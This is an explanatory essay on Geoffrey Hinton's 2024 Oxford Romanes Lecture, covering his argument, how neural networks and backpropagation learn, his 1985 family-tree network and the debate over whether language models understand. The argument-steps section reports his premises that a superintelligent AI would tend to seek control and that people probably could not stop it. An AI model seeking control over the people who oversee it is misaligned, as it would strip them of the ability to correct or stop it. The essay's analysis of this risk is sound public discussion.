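# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Romanes Lecture, "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?"

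## What was the Romanes Lecture, and what did Hinton set out to show?

On 19 February 2024, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, the University of Oxford's annual public lecture, in the Sheldonian Theatre. He titled it "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" and answered that it probably will. He argued that the programs behind chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, already understand what they say, that digital computers can learn in a way brains cannot match, and that an AI much more intelligent than people would tend to seek control.

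The biologist George John Romanes offered in 1891 to fund a yearly lecture at Oxford, and William Gladstone gave the first one in 1892. The Vice-Chancellor invites the speaker, who may come from the arts, science or literature. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* page lists Winston Churchill, Iris Murdoch and Karl Popper among past speakers, and has no entry for 2023. Hinton's lecture was free to anyone who registered for a ticket, according to the Sheldonian Theatre's *University of Oxford Romanes Lecture with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), so he could not assume the audience knew any computer science.

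### The speaker and his change of mind

Hinton, then 76 and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had worked on neural networks since he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, he recalled that nearly everyone there, including his supervisor, told him he was wasting his time, and that he kept asking for another six months. He had planned a machine called LUDWIG (Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar) for his thesis, but spent many years on simpler problems, such as recognising handwritten characters.

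He later helped introduce backpropagation, the method most neural networks now use to learn. In 2012 his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, with his help, built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success led many researchers to adopt neural networks. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked half-time for Google for ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after the Oxford lecture.

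Hinton left Google around the start of May 2023. A report in the student newspaper Cherwell, *"Godfather of AI" gives lecture on AI and its risks*, repeats the familiar account that he quit so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. But a year later, Hinton told Galanos that he left at the end of April "because I was old", and used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the threat to human survival because many researchers dismissed it as science fiction, while people already recognised the other threats.

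Hinton's warning was based on a new estimate of how soon a superintelligence might arrive. Two reports of the lecture agree that he now expected it much sooner, but they differ on his earlier estimate. According to the University of Oxford's news report, *Romanes Lecture*, he had thought it could take up to a century. Richard Lofthouse (2024), in *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea*, written for Oxford's alumni, says that Hinton began 2023 believing the threat was several decades away.

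For most of his career Hinton assumed that artificial networks would get better as researchers made them more like brains, but he stopped believing this early in 2023. The brain-like learning procedures he had been developing at Google worked in small networks but, unlike backpropagation, did not scale up. He also came to see how much digital models gain from sharing what they learn. In an interview before the lecture, he told the Financial Times that because of this advantage he had come to think digital models might be "a better form of intelligence".

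### The terms of the argument

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the signal passing through it counts. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and sends out a signal of its own. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. It learns by changing them until its outputs improve, without anyone writing the rules of the task into the program.

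A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Hinton's example chatbots, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, run on language models. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. None existed when Hinton gave the lecture.

### Earlier versions of the talk

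Hinton had been revising the talk for nine months before he brought it to Oxford. He gave the first version in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, under the title "Two Paths to Intelligence". One of the hosts, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advertised it in *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023) as a lecture on the risks of AI. But the abstract, which also appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), is about hardware and mentions danger only in its last clause, where Hinton wrote that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people.

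In the abstract, Hinton reasoned that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but in return they can all run exactly the same computation. A machine that learns what to do could give up this interchangeability and use the quirks of its own analog circuits, which work with continuously varying quantities rather than exact digits, to run on very little power. But its knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed, unless a newer machine had learned to imitate its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies of one model can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. They can also use backpropagation. Hinton concluded that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation.

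Hinton added the question of understanding in July, in a keynote to computational linguists. He kept the title of his Cambridge talk, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, but the abstract (Hinton, 2023) began with the history of neural language models and whether they understand what they are saying.

By the time Hinton spoke in Toronto on 27 October, the talk had the title he would use at Oxford. The abstract in the University of Toronto's *Visionary Thinkers* notice is largely the Cambridge text, with additions. Hinton now described a digital model as "immortal" and said that pooling weight changes lets chatbots learn "thousands of times more than any one person". In a new ending, he argued that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. But he thought people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control,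 so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, used the same abstract for a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) dates to 11 December.

Toronto billed its event as a "scholarly talk", and the order of topics fits that description. According to the time-coded outline in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, Hinton went straight from his overview to eleven minutes on the two ways to do computation. He then spent ten minutes on whether language models understand, nearly twenty on the first neural language model, and under eight on controlling a superintelligence. He finished with six minutes on whether digital intelligence has subjective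 experience, then took questions for most of an hour.

For Oxford he cut about a third of the running time and reordered the talk. According to Cherwell, he opened by promising a "genuine public lecture" covering how AI works, his reasons for believing that it understands, and its dangers. He moved the comparison of digital and analog computation, which had opened the Toronto talk, to the end, and put an explanation of what neural networks are and how they learn near the start. He also gave the threats, including the everyday ones, a separate part. Subjective experience does not appear in either summary of the Oxford slides. I think these changes were sensible for a lay audience, since the hardware argument means little to someone who does not yet know what a weight is. He gave a talk under the same title on 2 June 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*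 page.

### The order of the Oxford lecture

The order given here comes from those two slide summaries, not the recording. A short post, *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), reproduces the four points of Hinton's overview slide. A longer one, *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, covers the slides one by one, except those on risks.

Hinton opened by contrasting two approaches to building an intelligent machine. Symbolic AI treats intelligence as reasoning with explicit symbols and rules and leaves learning for later, while the neural approach starts from learning. (The longer summary mislabels the two approaches on this slide as digital and biological intelligence; both are ways of making AI.) He had earlier begun his Turing Award lecture with the same contrast, as the transcript in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* shows.

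He then explained how a network learns. He started with an impractically slow method, which changes a single weight and keeps the change if the output improves. Next he described backpropagation, which works out how to adjust all the weights together. He used image recognition as his example and cited AlexNet's 2012 victory as evidence that backpropagation works.

Language came next and took up more slides than any other subject in the longer summary. Hinton described the doubts of the linguist Noam Chomsky and symbolic AI researchers, and answered them with a tiny language model he had built in 1985 to learn family relationships. He then turned to today's large models, discussing the charge that they are glorified autocomplete, their tendency to invent facts, and an example of GPT-4 reasoning through a question.

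Hinton then discussed the dangers of AI, covering faked voices and videos, job losses, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybercrime, deliberate pandemics and discrimination before turning to the possibility that a superintelligence takes over. Lofthouse describes the lecture as ending with these predictions, but on the overview slide they are the third of four parts, before the comparison between digital and analog networks. In his heading for that last part, as the shorter summary reproduces it, Hinton promised to explain "why this difference is so scary".

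According to the longer summary, Hinton concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of digital intelligence surpassing biological intelligence within 20 years. The Financial Times column took his answer to the title question to be "almost certainly, yes". The two are compatible because the 50 per cent estimate covers only those 20 years. The estimate is also about surpassing people, while the title question is about replacing them, and Hinton needed further premises to get from one to the other.

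### The argument in steps

Hinton did not number his premises. Put in logical order, which is not quite the order of the slides, they come to this:

1. A neural network can learn from examples what a task requires, without anyone giving it the rules.
2. Large language models are networks of this kind, and they really do understand the sentences they take in and produce.
3. Engineers can copy a digital model's weights exactly, so many copies can learn from different data and pool the results. Brains cannot do this.
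4. Backpropagation, which suits digital hardware, scales better than any learning procedure that researchers have found for analog hardware.
5. Therefore, given enough energy, digital intelligence will probably surpass human intelligence, perhaps within 20 years.
6. An AI that can set its own subgoals, meaning aims it adopts because they help it reach other aims, will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any aim.
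7. People probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control.
8. Therefore digital intelligence may replace biological intelligence, unless someone finds out how to ensure that it never wants control.

Premise 2 builds on premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 are about hardware and learning procedures, and someone who thinks chatbots understand nothing can accept both. Step 5 also needs premise 2 to rule out the possibility that chatbots learn only shallow word statistics, because thousands of copies pooling those statistics would not add up to a superior intelligence. Premise 4 also leaves a gap, since nobody knows what learning procedure the brain uses, and a comparison with the analog procedures researchers have tried is only indirect evidence about it.

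Premise 6 does not depend on digital hardware and would apply equally to a superintelligence that ran on analog circuits. Premise 7 matters only if step 5 comes true, and step 8 depends on 5, 6 and 7 together. Most of the nearer dangers on Hinton's list do not depend on any of the later steps. Faked videos and mass surveillance, for example, do harm whether or not any machine ever overtakes people.

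It is debatable how much Hinton's argument depends on premise 2. A system that planned well enough to gain power would be dangerous whether or not philosophers called its planning "understanding", so step 8 could still hold if Hinton lost the argument over that word. He had a practical reason to defend the premise anyway. In the interview with Galanos, he complained that people dismissed the existential threat because they thought language models were "just stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability with no grasp of meaning.

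### The record

The main record of the lecture is a video. A mirror site's listing, Clip.Africa's *will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, gives its length as 36 minutes and 54 seconds, and Hinton's University of Toronto web page rounds it up to 40 minutes. Oxford University Press has generally published the text of Romanes Lectures, but the University of Oxford's page for this one, *Romanes Lecture* (2024), has a biography of Hinton and no transcript.

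That makes the press reports more important, but some of their quotations need care. The University of Oxford, Cherwell and Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, all quote Hinton as saying that "it is unlikely that we could stop it". The sentence matches the abstract of October 2023 almost word for word, as do Gardels's longer quotations about mortal and immortal computation. Hinton may have spoken these lines at Oxford, but the reporters may equally have copied them from the abstract. The university also changed one phrase. Hinton had written that digital intelligences "did not evolve", which describes their origin. The university wrote that digital intelligence "does not evolve", which is a claim about its future. That claim is hard to reconcile with his warning, which Gardels reports, that competing superintelligences would go through a kind of natural selection.

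It is unclear whether anyone recorded the audience's questions. The University of Oxford's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton* lists the event from 17.30 to 18.30, and Lofthouse put the lecture at forty minutes. That leaves about twenty minutes for the formalities and any discussion, and the video is too short to include much of either.

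## How does a neural network learn, and what did the 1985 family-tree network show?

Hinton's first premise was that a network can learn what a task requires without anyone giving it the rules. This was a minority view for most of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, the slides for an earlier talk, Hinton called the dispute with symbolic AI "the sixty year battle for the soul of AI". His side put learning ahead of reasoning, and symbolic AI did the reverse.

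To write a symbolic program about families, a programmer chooses a notation for facts and writes rules that derive new facts from old ones. With a neural network, the programmer instead chooses how many units it has and how they connect, then supplies examples, and the learning procedure sets the weights.

Hinton acknowledges in his slides that symbolic AI "wiped out" the simple neural networks of the 1960s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explained in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that those networks did not learn their own features. In a perceptron, an early kind of network, people fixed the feature detectors by hand, and the network learned only how much each feature should count. To work without people writing its rules, a network had to learn the features too.

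### Layers of feature detectors

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph shows a bird. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. No single pixel is evidence of a bird, because birds come in all colours and can be anywhere in the picture. The network therefore needs layers of units between the pixels and the answer. Researchers call these units hidden because they belong to neither the input nor the output.

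A unit in the first hidden layer might have positive weights from one column of pixels and negative weights from the column beside it. The signals cancel if the columns are equally bright, but the unit becomes active if the first is bright and the second dark, so it detects a vertical edge. Units in the next layer combine edges. Two edges that meet in a sharp point may be a beak, and a ring of edges may be an eye. In a higher layer, a unit responds to a beak and an eye in the right positions, which suggests a bird's head. The output unit adds up the evidence from heads, wings and feet.

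A patient engineer could set such weights by hand, but would have to start again to detect cars. A network that learns starts with small random weights, which detect nothing useful, and adjusts them to reduce its errors.

In the 1986 networks, a unit whose weighted inputs add up to x outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with x. Because the rise is smooth, a tiny change in any weight makes a tiny, calculable change in the output.

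### Two ways to change the weights

Hinton first described a slow method of trial and error, which changes one weight at a time and keeps the changes that help. According to *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, his slide compared it to genetic mutation. The method is slow because each trial tests only one weight and must use enough examples to show that the change helps in general, not just on one picture. A network with a million weights needs about a million trials to test each weight once, and every weight needs many adjustments.

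Backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights together, needs a measure of error, which researchers also call the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between the actual output y and the desired output d, summed over all output units and training examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

For each weight w, the method computes ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose. It then moves every weight the other way:

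Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here Δw is the change in the weight and ε is the step size, a small number that the researcher picks. This downhill movement is called gradient descent.

The smallest possible example is a network with one weight, where output = w × x. Let the input x be 2, the weight w be 0.5 and the target be 3. The output is 1 and the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is (output − target) × x, which is −2 × 2 = −4. It is negative, so raising the weight slightly will reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.4 to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72. A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26, and further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly 3. The step has to be small because, with a step size of 0.5, the weight would jump to 2.5, the output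 would overshoot to 5, and the loss would be 2 again.

Trial and error works nearly as well as backpropagation here. Trying a weight of 0.6 lowers the loss to 1.62, while trying 0.4 raises it to 2.42. Backpropagation's advantage appears only when a network has many weights in several layers.

A second weight, v = 1, placed after the first shows where the name comes from. The hidden unit's value is w × x = 1, and the output is v × 1 = 1, as before. The error signal at the output is 1 − 3 = −2. Multiplying it by the hidden unit's value gives the derivative for v, −2. Multiplying it by v instead carries it back to the hidden unit, where it is again −2. Multiplying that by x gives the derivative for w, −4. If a hundred weights fed into that hidden unit, all their derivatives could be computed from the same signal. One step changes w to 0.9 and v to 1.2, and the loss falls to 0.35.

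Hinton (1986) noted in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass that produces the output. So getting the derivatives for all the weights takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, while trial and error needs a forward pass for each weight.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights. It can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm, and that adding a few connections usually let gradient descent get around such minima. They also noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants of the procedure. In its existing form, they wrote, the procedure was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

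Their first demonstration was a problem that a network cannot solve without hidden units. Six inputs are each on or off, and the network has to detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. A single input gives no evidence either way. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, a network with just two hidden units had learned a solution that nobody had given it. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The three pairs of weights had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevented any asymmetrical pattern from cancelling.

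### AlexNet

The public success of backpropagation came much later, in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

The slide summary gives the lecture's figures as 16 and 25 per cent. Neither is a correct rounding of the published number, and together they understate the gap. The summary calls 25 per cent the previous best, so that figure may refer to an older system rather than the runner-up.

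AlexNet had about 60 million learned weights in eight layers, so one round of trial and error, testing each weight once, would have taken about 60 million trials. Its result showed that learned features could beat features designed by people on a task that supporters of both approaches took seriously. It doesn't show that backpropagation alone was responsible, since the team also used fast graphics processors and several newer training techniques.

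### Two theories of meaning

To discuss language, Hinton went back to a much smaller network, which he dates to 1985 and published in 1986. The University of Oxford credits him as the first to use backpropagation to learn word embeddings (feature vectors for words), and he did so with this network.

Hinton built the family-tree network to join two theories of what a concept is. In the structuralist theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relationships to other concepts. Tuesday, for example, is the day after Monday and before Wednesday. In the componential theory, a concept is a set of features, and Tuesday resembles Wednesday because the two share nearly all their features. According to the slide summary of the lecture, he attributed the first theory to symbolic AI and the second to psychology.

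Each theory had a weakness when Hinton tried to build it into a network. The natural structuralist design gives each concept a single unit and stores relationships in the connections. But the units don't encode similarity between concepts, so what the network learns about one concept does not carry over to similar ones. The componential theory's feature sets allow this transfer, but the theory explained little about structured facts, such as who hit whom.

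Hinton represented each concept by a feature vector and made the network discover the features by learning relationships. Earlier networks had also generalised sensibly, but often because the experimenter had picked similar patterns for similar concepts, and Hinton wanted the network to choose the patterns itself.

### The family-tree network

The network had to learn two invented family trees, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve people in three generations, and the trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart, as Colin does in Alfonso. Each fact about the families is a triple, such as "Colin has-father James". There are twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

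The network was given the first two terms of a triple and had to produce the third. Hinton calls it a language model because it predicts the last word of a three-word sentence. The two trees yield 104 cases, counting each question once even if it has more than one right answer. "Colin has-aunt", for example, has two, Margaret and Jennifer. Counting every answer separately gives 112 triples.

| Layer | Units | Incoming weights |
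|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the person, 12 for the relationship | none |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship | 144 and 72 |
| Central | 12 | 144 |
| Fourth | 6 | 72 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer | 144 |

The table adds up to 576 weights, excluding the biases, which set how easily each unit becomes active. Each person has one input unit, which is on only when the question is about that person. This code makes all people equally similar, so it doesn't show that Colin and Charlotte are siblings. The information then has to pass through six units. With so few units for 24 people, training strongly favors describing them by features they share, because this lowers the error.

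Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases and held back the other four. The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and the network went through the 100 cases 1,500 times, changing its weights after each sweep. Each change also included a fraction of the previous one, which sped up learning. Hinton likened this to a ball rolling down the error surface through a thick liquid. He also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that useless weights faded and the rest were easier to interpret. Without the shrinking, the error became negligible after 573 sweeps.

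After training, the network answered all 100 training questions correctly, with output above 0.8 for the right people and below 0.2 for everyone else. Hinton did not find that surprising. The real test was the four questions he had held back. He trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, and counted an answer as right if the correct person's unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. One network got all four right and the other got three. Rumelhart and colleagues' account of the experiment in *Nature* mentions only the perfect score.

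Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people. The network also could not have got these answers by noting which names tend to occur together, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other people but never with the correct answer. Simple correlations would therefore have favored wrong answers.

### What the hidden units represented

Because the network was small, Hinton could draw all the weights into a unit and see which people made it active. One of the six units representing people mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with medium activity for the middle generation. A third encoded which branch of the family someone belonged to. The network learned these features during training, since none of them was in the input.

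Most of the person units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar feature vectors. The network could therefore use what it learned about one family to help with the other. The similarity also led the network to slightly activate the corresponding person in the wrong family in every test case.

At first Hinton was surprised that no person unit encoded sex. The network learned features that helped it answer the questions it was given, and it probably didn't need this one because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female, and one of the six relationship units served only to predict the answer's sex. Hinton expected that including a relationship such as "spouse", which fits either sex, would have made the network encode the first person's sex as well.

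The central layer combines the features in small steps, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For "Colin has-aunt", Colin's features include being English and in the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up, so the answer should be an English woman of the middle generation. That description fits Margaret, Jennifer and Colin's mother Victoria, so the network needs further features to rule out Victoria.

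In 1986 Hinton said that one could describe a unit simply by listing the people for whom it is active, and so avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" a word like "old". By the time of the Romanes Lecture, he was willing to address such questions.

### The same knowledge as a rule

A symbolic program would handle the family trees with explicit rules. Hinton's slides include the rule that if the mother of X is Y and the husband of Y is Z, then the father of X is Z. If Colin's mother is Victoria and Victoria's husband is James, the program would infer that Colin's father is James.

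For this task, the rule has several advantages over the network. It is exact, anyone can check it, and it applies immediately to a new family. The network needed 1,500 sweeps through its examples and still got a question wrong in one run. It also has no input unit for a new person, so someone would have to add one and train the network to use it.

But the rule works only because the families are conventional. If Victoria had remarried, the rule would give Colin's stepfather as his father. The programmer could add an exception for that, then others for adoption and unmarried parents. According to the slide summary, Hinton's objection was that explicit rules become impractical at scale. A network can learn exceptions from more examples. It stores weights that usually produce the answers a rule about mothers and husbands would give, without storing the rule itself.

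Hinton compared the network's task to a scientist's. The laws of chemistry are easier to find once someone has supplied the terms "acid", "salt" and "base", whereas the network had to find its terms and laws together. But he added that a scientist would not normally be satisfied with a huge number of statistical "laws" that needed heavy computation to make a prediction.

### How much can four test questions show?

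The experiment showed that a network starting from random weights can invent a feature like "generation" just by correcting its errors, which one could reasonably have doubted before. One small network is enough to show that this is possible.

The result is much weaker evidence of how well the method works in general. The test had only four questions, all about people who had appeared in other triples during training. The families had no exceptions and the data had no mistakes. When many triples were missing from the training set, the network generalised poorly. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later reported a different method that generalised better on family relationships than any published before it.

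The network also had more help than the phrase "without rules" suggests, because Hinton had already divided each fact into a person, a relationship and an answer, and given each its own group of units. He called his choice of network somewhat arbitrary and said he was only showing that the task could be done in at least one way. He knew of no general theory of how a learner should generalise from examples, so he could only show sensible results in particular cases.

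The 1986 papers plainly describe only three of the network's six person units. This somewhat qualifies Hinton's statement, in the abstract for his 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol, that the model's small size made it possible to see what features it learned and how they interacted.

### From the family tree to modern language models

Hinton also described today's large language models as descendants of this network. They share its basic method of turning words into feature vectors, letting the features interact to predict the next word, and using backpropagation to adjust the weights based on the error. The small network cannot show whether this amounts to understanding.

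GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 300 million times as many as the family-tree network. Hinton's network learned from 100 questions with a vocabulary of 36 names and relationships, whereas GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words and word fragments of ordinary text that was not written to teach it. The variety of real text gives a large model far more to learn, but it also makes the kind of test Hinton ran much harder, because it is difficult to be sure that a question is new to the model.

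In the family-tree network, "Colin" always produces the same six numbers in the person units, which works when there is only one Colin. In a footnote to the 1986 paper, Hinton pointed out that this would not work for real language. A word like "bank" has several meanings, so a network has to use the whole phrase or sentence to choose between them instead of converting each word separately.

Modern language models handle this with attention. For each word, the model calculates how relevant the other words available to it are, and mixes information from the most relevant ones into that word's feature vector. In "she rowed to the river bank", information from "river" and "rowed" shifts the vector for "bank" towards the meaning "side of a river". The model repeats this process in dozens of layers. Attention also lets it use text of varying length, whereas the family-tree network always took two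 inputs.

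## Why did Hinton say that language models understand?

Hinton's family-tree network could complete statements about two invented families. At Oxford, he moved from this network to chatbots that answer questions about almost anything. According to the Financial Times, he told the audience, "I am making a very strong claim that these models do understand." He meant "understand" literally, as people use the word about one another.

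### From prediction to understanding

Pieced together from the lecture's slides and his other talks, the argument runs like this:

1. A language model turns each word into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings.
2. The vectors interact. Layer by layer, each word's vector changes to suit the words around it, until the model can give a probability for every possible next word.
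3. Nothing can predict the next word well, across all kinds of text, unless its features and their interactions capture what the text means.
4. People probably understand language in much the same way, through features that interact.
5. So a model that predicts well enough understands, much as people do.

Few critics dispute steps 1 and 2, which describe how the programs run. The argument depends on step 3. In training, the model's error for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Backpropagation changes the weights to lower the average error over a huge body of text.

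A model can remove much of its error by learning grammar and stock phrases, but not all of it. Suppose that in one version of a story Mara leaves her ice cream on a radiator while she goes to lunch, and in another she leaves it in the freezer. The ice cream melts only in the first. To get the probabilities right in both, the model needs features that represent where the ice cream is and what heat does to it. Ordinary text contains far too many such cases for a model to learn a separate trick for each.

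Hinton said in 2023 that by training something to predict really well, "you're actually forcing it to understand". *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, disputes this. Its writer, a statistician, describes hearing a problem in a research meeting, remembering a related one and offering a response, and calls that glorified autocomplete too. If so, some useful answers need little understanding when they are given. But the statistician has stock answers to give because somebody once worked them out, and Hinton's claim is about predicting all kinds of text, including text for which no stock answer exists.

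Step 3 also combines a claim about performance, that models give sensible answers even to new questions, with a claim about mechanism, that they do it with features that stand for what the words mean. The philosopher Ned Block showed in 1981 that good performance does not establish the mechanism. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. It would talk as well as a person without understanding anything. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations to store, but the example means that Hinton has to show how the models produce their answers as well as that the answers are good.

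Step 4 is the least certain, though Hinton has been confident about it. R&D World quoted him in August 2024 as calling it "very clear" that people understand language much as these models do, and his 2025 abstract for the University of Bristol describes them as by far the best model we have of how people understand it. There is some evidence for his view. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein et al., 2022) reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast. The recordings carried information about a coming word before the speaker said it, and feature vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, helped predict the recorded activity. However, two systems can make similar predictions by different means.

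Hinton also argues from the history of language models. In a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026), he pointed out that they began as models of human cognition. This is true of his 1985 network, but a designer's purpose is poor evidence that the brain works the same way, and engineers kept most later additions because they improved the results.

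### The autocomplete objection

Hinton rejected the common objection that language models are just glorified autocomplete and so don't understand. He said that older autocomplete worked by counting word sequences, which language models don't do.

To finish the phrase "fish and", an old program looks in a table for the words that followed those two in its source text:

P(chips | fish and) = count(fish and chips) / count(fish and)

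This does not work for longer stretches of text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 27 trillion possible three-word sequences. GPT-3's training text contained roughly 300 billion words and word fragments, which could cover only about 1 per cent of those sequences even if none repeated. A table of ten-word sequences would be almost entirely empty, so the program could not distinguish a sensible new sentence from gibberish.

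A language model has no such table. If it has learned that cats chase mice, and its vector for "kitten" is close to its vector for "cat", it will assign a fairly high probability to "the kitten chased the mouse" the first time it processes the sentence. It stores weights, not text, although weights can sometimes reproduce long passages almost word for word, as Marcus objected in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*.

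Hinton is right about the old programs, and his answer refutes the idea that a chatbot is a bigger version of one. It doesn't show that a chatbot understands, because a critic can accept that the model uses features and still deny that they mean anything to it. "Predicting the next word" also describes chatbot training less completely than it did in 2024, because companies have since added a lot of training that rewards models for solving problems correctly.

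### The painted rooms

Hinton supported his theoretical case with examples. *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* lists a demonstration of GPT-4's reasoning among the Oxford slides. In his talks and interviews of that period, Hinton used a puzzle about paint. The rooms in his house are blue, white or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The task is to say what he should do, and why, if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time.

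GPT-4's answer to Hinton was to repaint the blue rooms white and leave the yellow ones, which would fade to white anyway. Hinton told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that the answer also described painting the yellow rooms as a waste of resources.

Simple word association would suggest painting every room that is not white. To do better, the model has to infer that the yellow rooms will not need painting, because one year is less than two. The answer therefore shows that GPT-4 could, at least once, combine an unusual fact with a goal and draw the right conclusion.

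GPT-4's answer is much weaker evidence about how it solved the puzzle, or how often it could. The paint puzzle may have been new to it, but GPT-4 had surely read many planning puzzles, some perhaps with the same structure, and nobody outside OpenAI could search its training data to check. Later models may well have read Hinton's puzzle along with the answer. A better test would change the details. For example, if yellow paint takes three years to fade, the homeowner has to paint the yellow rooms too. If white paint turns yellow within a year, he should put off painting until shortly before the deadline. A model that gets many such variants right is unlikely to be adapting one remembered solution.

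Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, also tested GPT-4 on 21 problems. In one, a woman called Mable has her heart rate measured at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that it could not tell. Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 was incapable of reasoning, despite occasional brilliance. This conclusion goes too far in the other direction, since 21 selected problems cannot show that a model never reasons.

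Hinton later found a failure himself. In a 2025 CBS interview, he told GPT-4 that Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and asked how many sisters Sally has. The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two, but GPT-4 got it wrong. Hinton admitted that he tends to trust it too much. According to Particle.news' *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton Reflects on GPT-4's Strengths and Limitations*, users soon reported that the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered correctly, though the riddle had already been broadcast by then.

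### Words that change shape

In lectures in 2025 and 2026, Hinton explained more fully what it means for features to interact. He compared words to Lego blocks, but with flexible shapes in thousands of dimensions instead of rigid shapes in three. There are tens of thousands of kinds of word. Instead of studs that fit into holes, each word has long, bendy arms with hands, and the hands fit into gloves on other words. When a word changes shape, its hands change too.

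On this account, understanding a sentence means finding a shape for every word so that the hands fit the gloves. An ambiguous word starts out with several rough shapes, and the words around it determine which one it takes. Hinton put this more exactly in Hobart, where he said that understanding consists of "associating mutually compatible feature vectors with the words in the sentence".

The picture explains how people can learn a word from a single use. Hinton's example was "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Nobody has heard the verb before, but the rest of the sentence narrows down what it could mean, and most people conclude that she hit him.

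He also compares understanding to protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids bends until compatible parts lie next to each other. In his abstract for MIT IMES's Judith Richter Lecture in May 2026, he contrasted this with the older view in symbolic AI that understanding a sentence means translating it into an internal symbolic structure.

This makes the claim about mechanism more definite, since researchers can look inside a model to see whether the vectors settle in this way. But it only explains how a sentence is interpreted. The words in "The moon is made of cheese" fit together well, yet someone who understands the sentence also knows what would make it true, and the fit between the words doesn't obviously provide that knowledge.

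### Chomsky and innate grammar

Children learn the grammar of their language within a few years, from incomplete and often ungrammatical speech. Chomsky infers that they are born with a basic plan of grammar, and he thinks machines that lack this plan do not understand language at all. In a 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull added that language models can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn human ones, so we can learn nothing about human language from the models' success.

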